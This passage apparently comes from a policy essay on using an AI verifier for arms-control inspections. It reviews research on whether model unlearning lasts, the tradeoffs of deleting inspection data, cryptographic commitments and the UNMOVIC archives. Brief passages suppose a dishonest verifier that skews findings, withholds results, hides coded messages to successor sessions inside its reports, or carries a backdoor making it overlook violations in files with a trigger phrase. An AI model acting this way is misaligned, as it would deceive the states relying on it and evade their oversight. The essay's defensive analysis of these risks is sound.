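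Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) found similar results in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*. One method reduced a model's accuracy on the text it should have forgotten from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the settings, and one brief round of retraining brought it back to about 77%. This test is less strict than Deeb and Roger's because the researchers retrained the model on the forgotten text itself, which may have taught it some of that text again. Retraining on unrelated text also raised accuracy, though more slowly. Xu and colleagues found only one case in which the loss seemed permanent and the rest of the model's knowledge survived.

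More computing power can make unlearning last longer. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) trains a new model to imitate one that has gone through unlearning, and finds that the unlearned knowledge is harder to restore in the new model. But training the new model from scratch takes substantial computing power. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, still cites the conclusion that existing methods mainly obscure knowledge, much as ordinary safety training does.

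In November 2026 a further study examined whether a provider could show a user that unlearning had happened. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, tested eleven methods against four requirements:

- The model forgets the requested data.
- It keeps its other knowledge.
- Outsiders can't tell from its answers what it has forgotten.
- The provider can measure a change that affects the requested data but not the rest.

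None of the methods met all four requirements. For the last one, the provider compares the probabilities that the original model and the changed model assign to a text. A large difference for the data it was asked to delete, and almost none for other data, counts as evidence of deletion.

The study's remedy would do little to reassure A, because the provider would still be running the original model, from which nothing has been deleted. The remedy first trains the changed model further, where necessary, to widen the gap. It then has the original model draft every answer and rejects drafts for which the gap is too large. On the study's measures, this makes the evidence of deletion as good as for a model that never saw the data.

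For now, the parties would do better to forbid training on their files. The verifier could read the files during a session without changing its weights, and the parties could check the weights' fingerprint before the next session. But the verifier would not improve by learning from past inspections.

### How deletion would affect leverage

Suppose deletion works perfectly and the verifier inspects both states together four times a year, for two weeks each time. It then holds their secrets for eight weeks a year. A thief who breaks in after ten years finds data from at most one inspection, instead of the forty inspections' worth that would have built up without deletion.

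Deletion would also weaken blackmail, because a verifier that had deleted a secret could not make another demand until it found the secret again. But it would find A's chip shortage again three months later, and at every inspection until A replaced the chips. Deletion therefore protects secrets about the past, such as a cancelled weapons project, better than secrets about lasting weaknesses.

Deleting the data might have its largest effect on what the verifier learns about governments. A verifier that kept ten years of cabinet papers could probably predict how each government behaves under pressure and tell which of its red lines are bluffs. If it deleted them after each inspection, it would have to infer this from the current files.

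But during the two weeks before the data is deleted, the verifier can still choose a misleading test, skew an estimate, withhold a finding or give biased advice. None of these requires memory of earlier inspections. The parties would also probably call for an extra inspection in a crisis, which would give the verifier both states' secrets when they mattered most. NDAI avoids much of this problem because its hardware releases nothing anyone could act on if the agents reach no deal, whereas a verifier has to report every time.

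Even after the data has really been deleted, A might keep deferring if it can't rule out a surviving copy, because it would still want to avoid offending whoever might hold one. A dishonest verifier could also leave messages for its successors. Each new session would need the earlier reports to know what the parties had promised to correct, and the verifier could hide a code in those reports, like the well-placed "unable to determine" described earlier.

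### What the parties would lose

Deletion makes some violations harder to detect. Suppose B has 55,000 licensed chips in spring and 50,000 in autumn, after moving 5,000 to a secret site and removing them from its records. A verifier that had deleted the spring count would find 50,000 chips with the right papers and would have no reason to ask about the other 5,000.

Appeals would also become difficult. If the verifier reports that B exceeded the training limit, B might reply that the verifier misread a log. B can produce the log, but A can't tell whether B has edited it since the inspection, and the verifier no longer has the version it read.

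The parties also could not audit old reports. Suppose an insider reveals that the developer trained the verifier to overlook violations in files containing a certain phrase. With the files deleted, the parties could not search them for the phrase to find out which of the last twelve reports were wrong. Deleting the verifier's daily record of its findings would also destroy the evidence needed to penalise late reports.

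In 1999, the United Nations replaced UNSCOM, its commission for weapons inspections in Iraq, with UNMOVIC, which inherited UNSCOM's archives. When inspectors returned to Iraq in 2002, they used those records to work out which weapons the government had still not accounted for. The Security Council ended UNMOVIC's mandate in 2007 and, according to Security Council Report, asked the secretary-general to keep strict control over information in the archives that could help others build weapons.

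It would have been hard to destroy only the dangerous parts, because most of the documents were "sprinkled in some way" with sensitive information, UNMOVIC's spokesman, Ewen Buchanan, told Arms Control Today. The commission published a long account of Iraq's weapons programmes after removing technical details that might help a weapons builder. The UN Security Council heard that summer that the commission had also removed the names of individuals, countries, and foreign companies and banks.

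The UN Security Council chose to seal the archives, and in the *Letter dated 21 November 2007 from the President of the Security Council* (2007), its members suggested restricting access to "confidential" information for 30 years. The companies and governments named in the files might have preferred to have them destroyed. But the files were the evidence behind the UN's published account, and future inspectors could learn from them. An AI verifier's operator could make the same case for keeping A's data, and could add that without the data nobody could show that the verifier had done its job properly.

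### Keeping commitments instead of files

The parties could avoid most of these losses by storing their own data. At the end of an inspection, the verifier would delete B's files but keep a cryptographic commitment to them, like the strings in Perry and Zhukov's system for warheads. B would have to keep the files for an agreed period, such as ten years. If a question came up later, B would produce the relevant file and the verifier would check it against the commitment.

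The verifier would need very little storage for this. A common method turns a file of any size into a string of 32 bytes. The verifier can then combine the strings in pairs and repeat this with the results until one string remains. For a million files, B could prove that any one of them was in the original set by supplying that file and about 20 intermediate strings.

Each file also needs a long random number, which B keeps with it. Otherwise, anyone who knew that B's stock was either 40,000 or 55,000 chips could compute the string for each figure and see which one matched.

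In autumn, B would have to produce its spring inventory. The verifier would compare the two counts, ask about the missing 5,000 chips, and delete both inventories. In an appeal, B could prove that a disputed log was the one the verifier had read. Auditors could rerun an old inspection on the same files with the same version of the verifier, and repeat it with the names of A and B swapped to check for bias. To reproduce the result exactly, they would also need a record of the verifier's random choices.

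B might still refuse to produce a file, or say that a fire had destroyed it. The treaty could treat a missing file as a violation, but this would sometimes punish an honest state for an accident. Without such a rule, B could withhold incriminating files and claim they were lost. Like the cryptographic proofs described earlier, a commitment also can't show that the original file was accurate.

The verifier's own notes also contain both states' secrets, so neither state can be allowed to keep them. The verifier could encrypt the notes and give each state half of the key, but then either state could block an audit of a report that had favoured it. Giving a neutral court a spare key would prevent this, but the court would become another target for spies.
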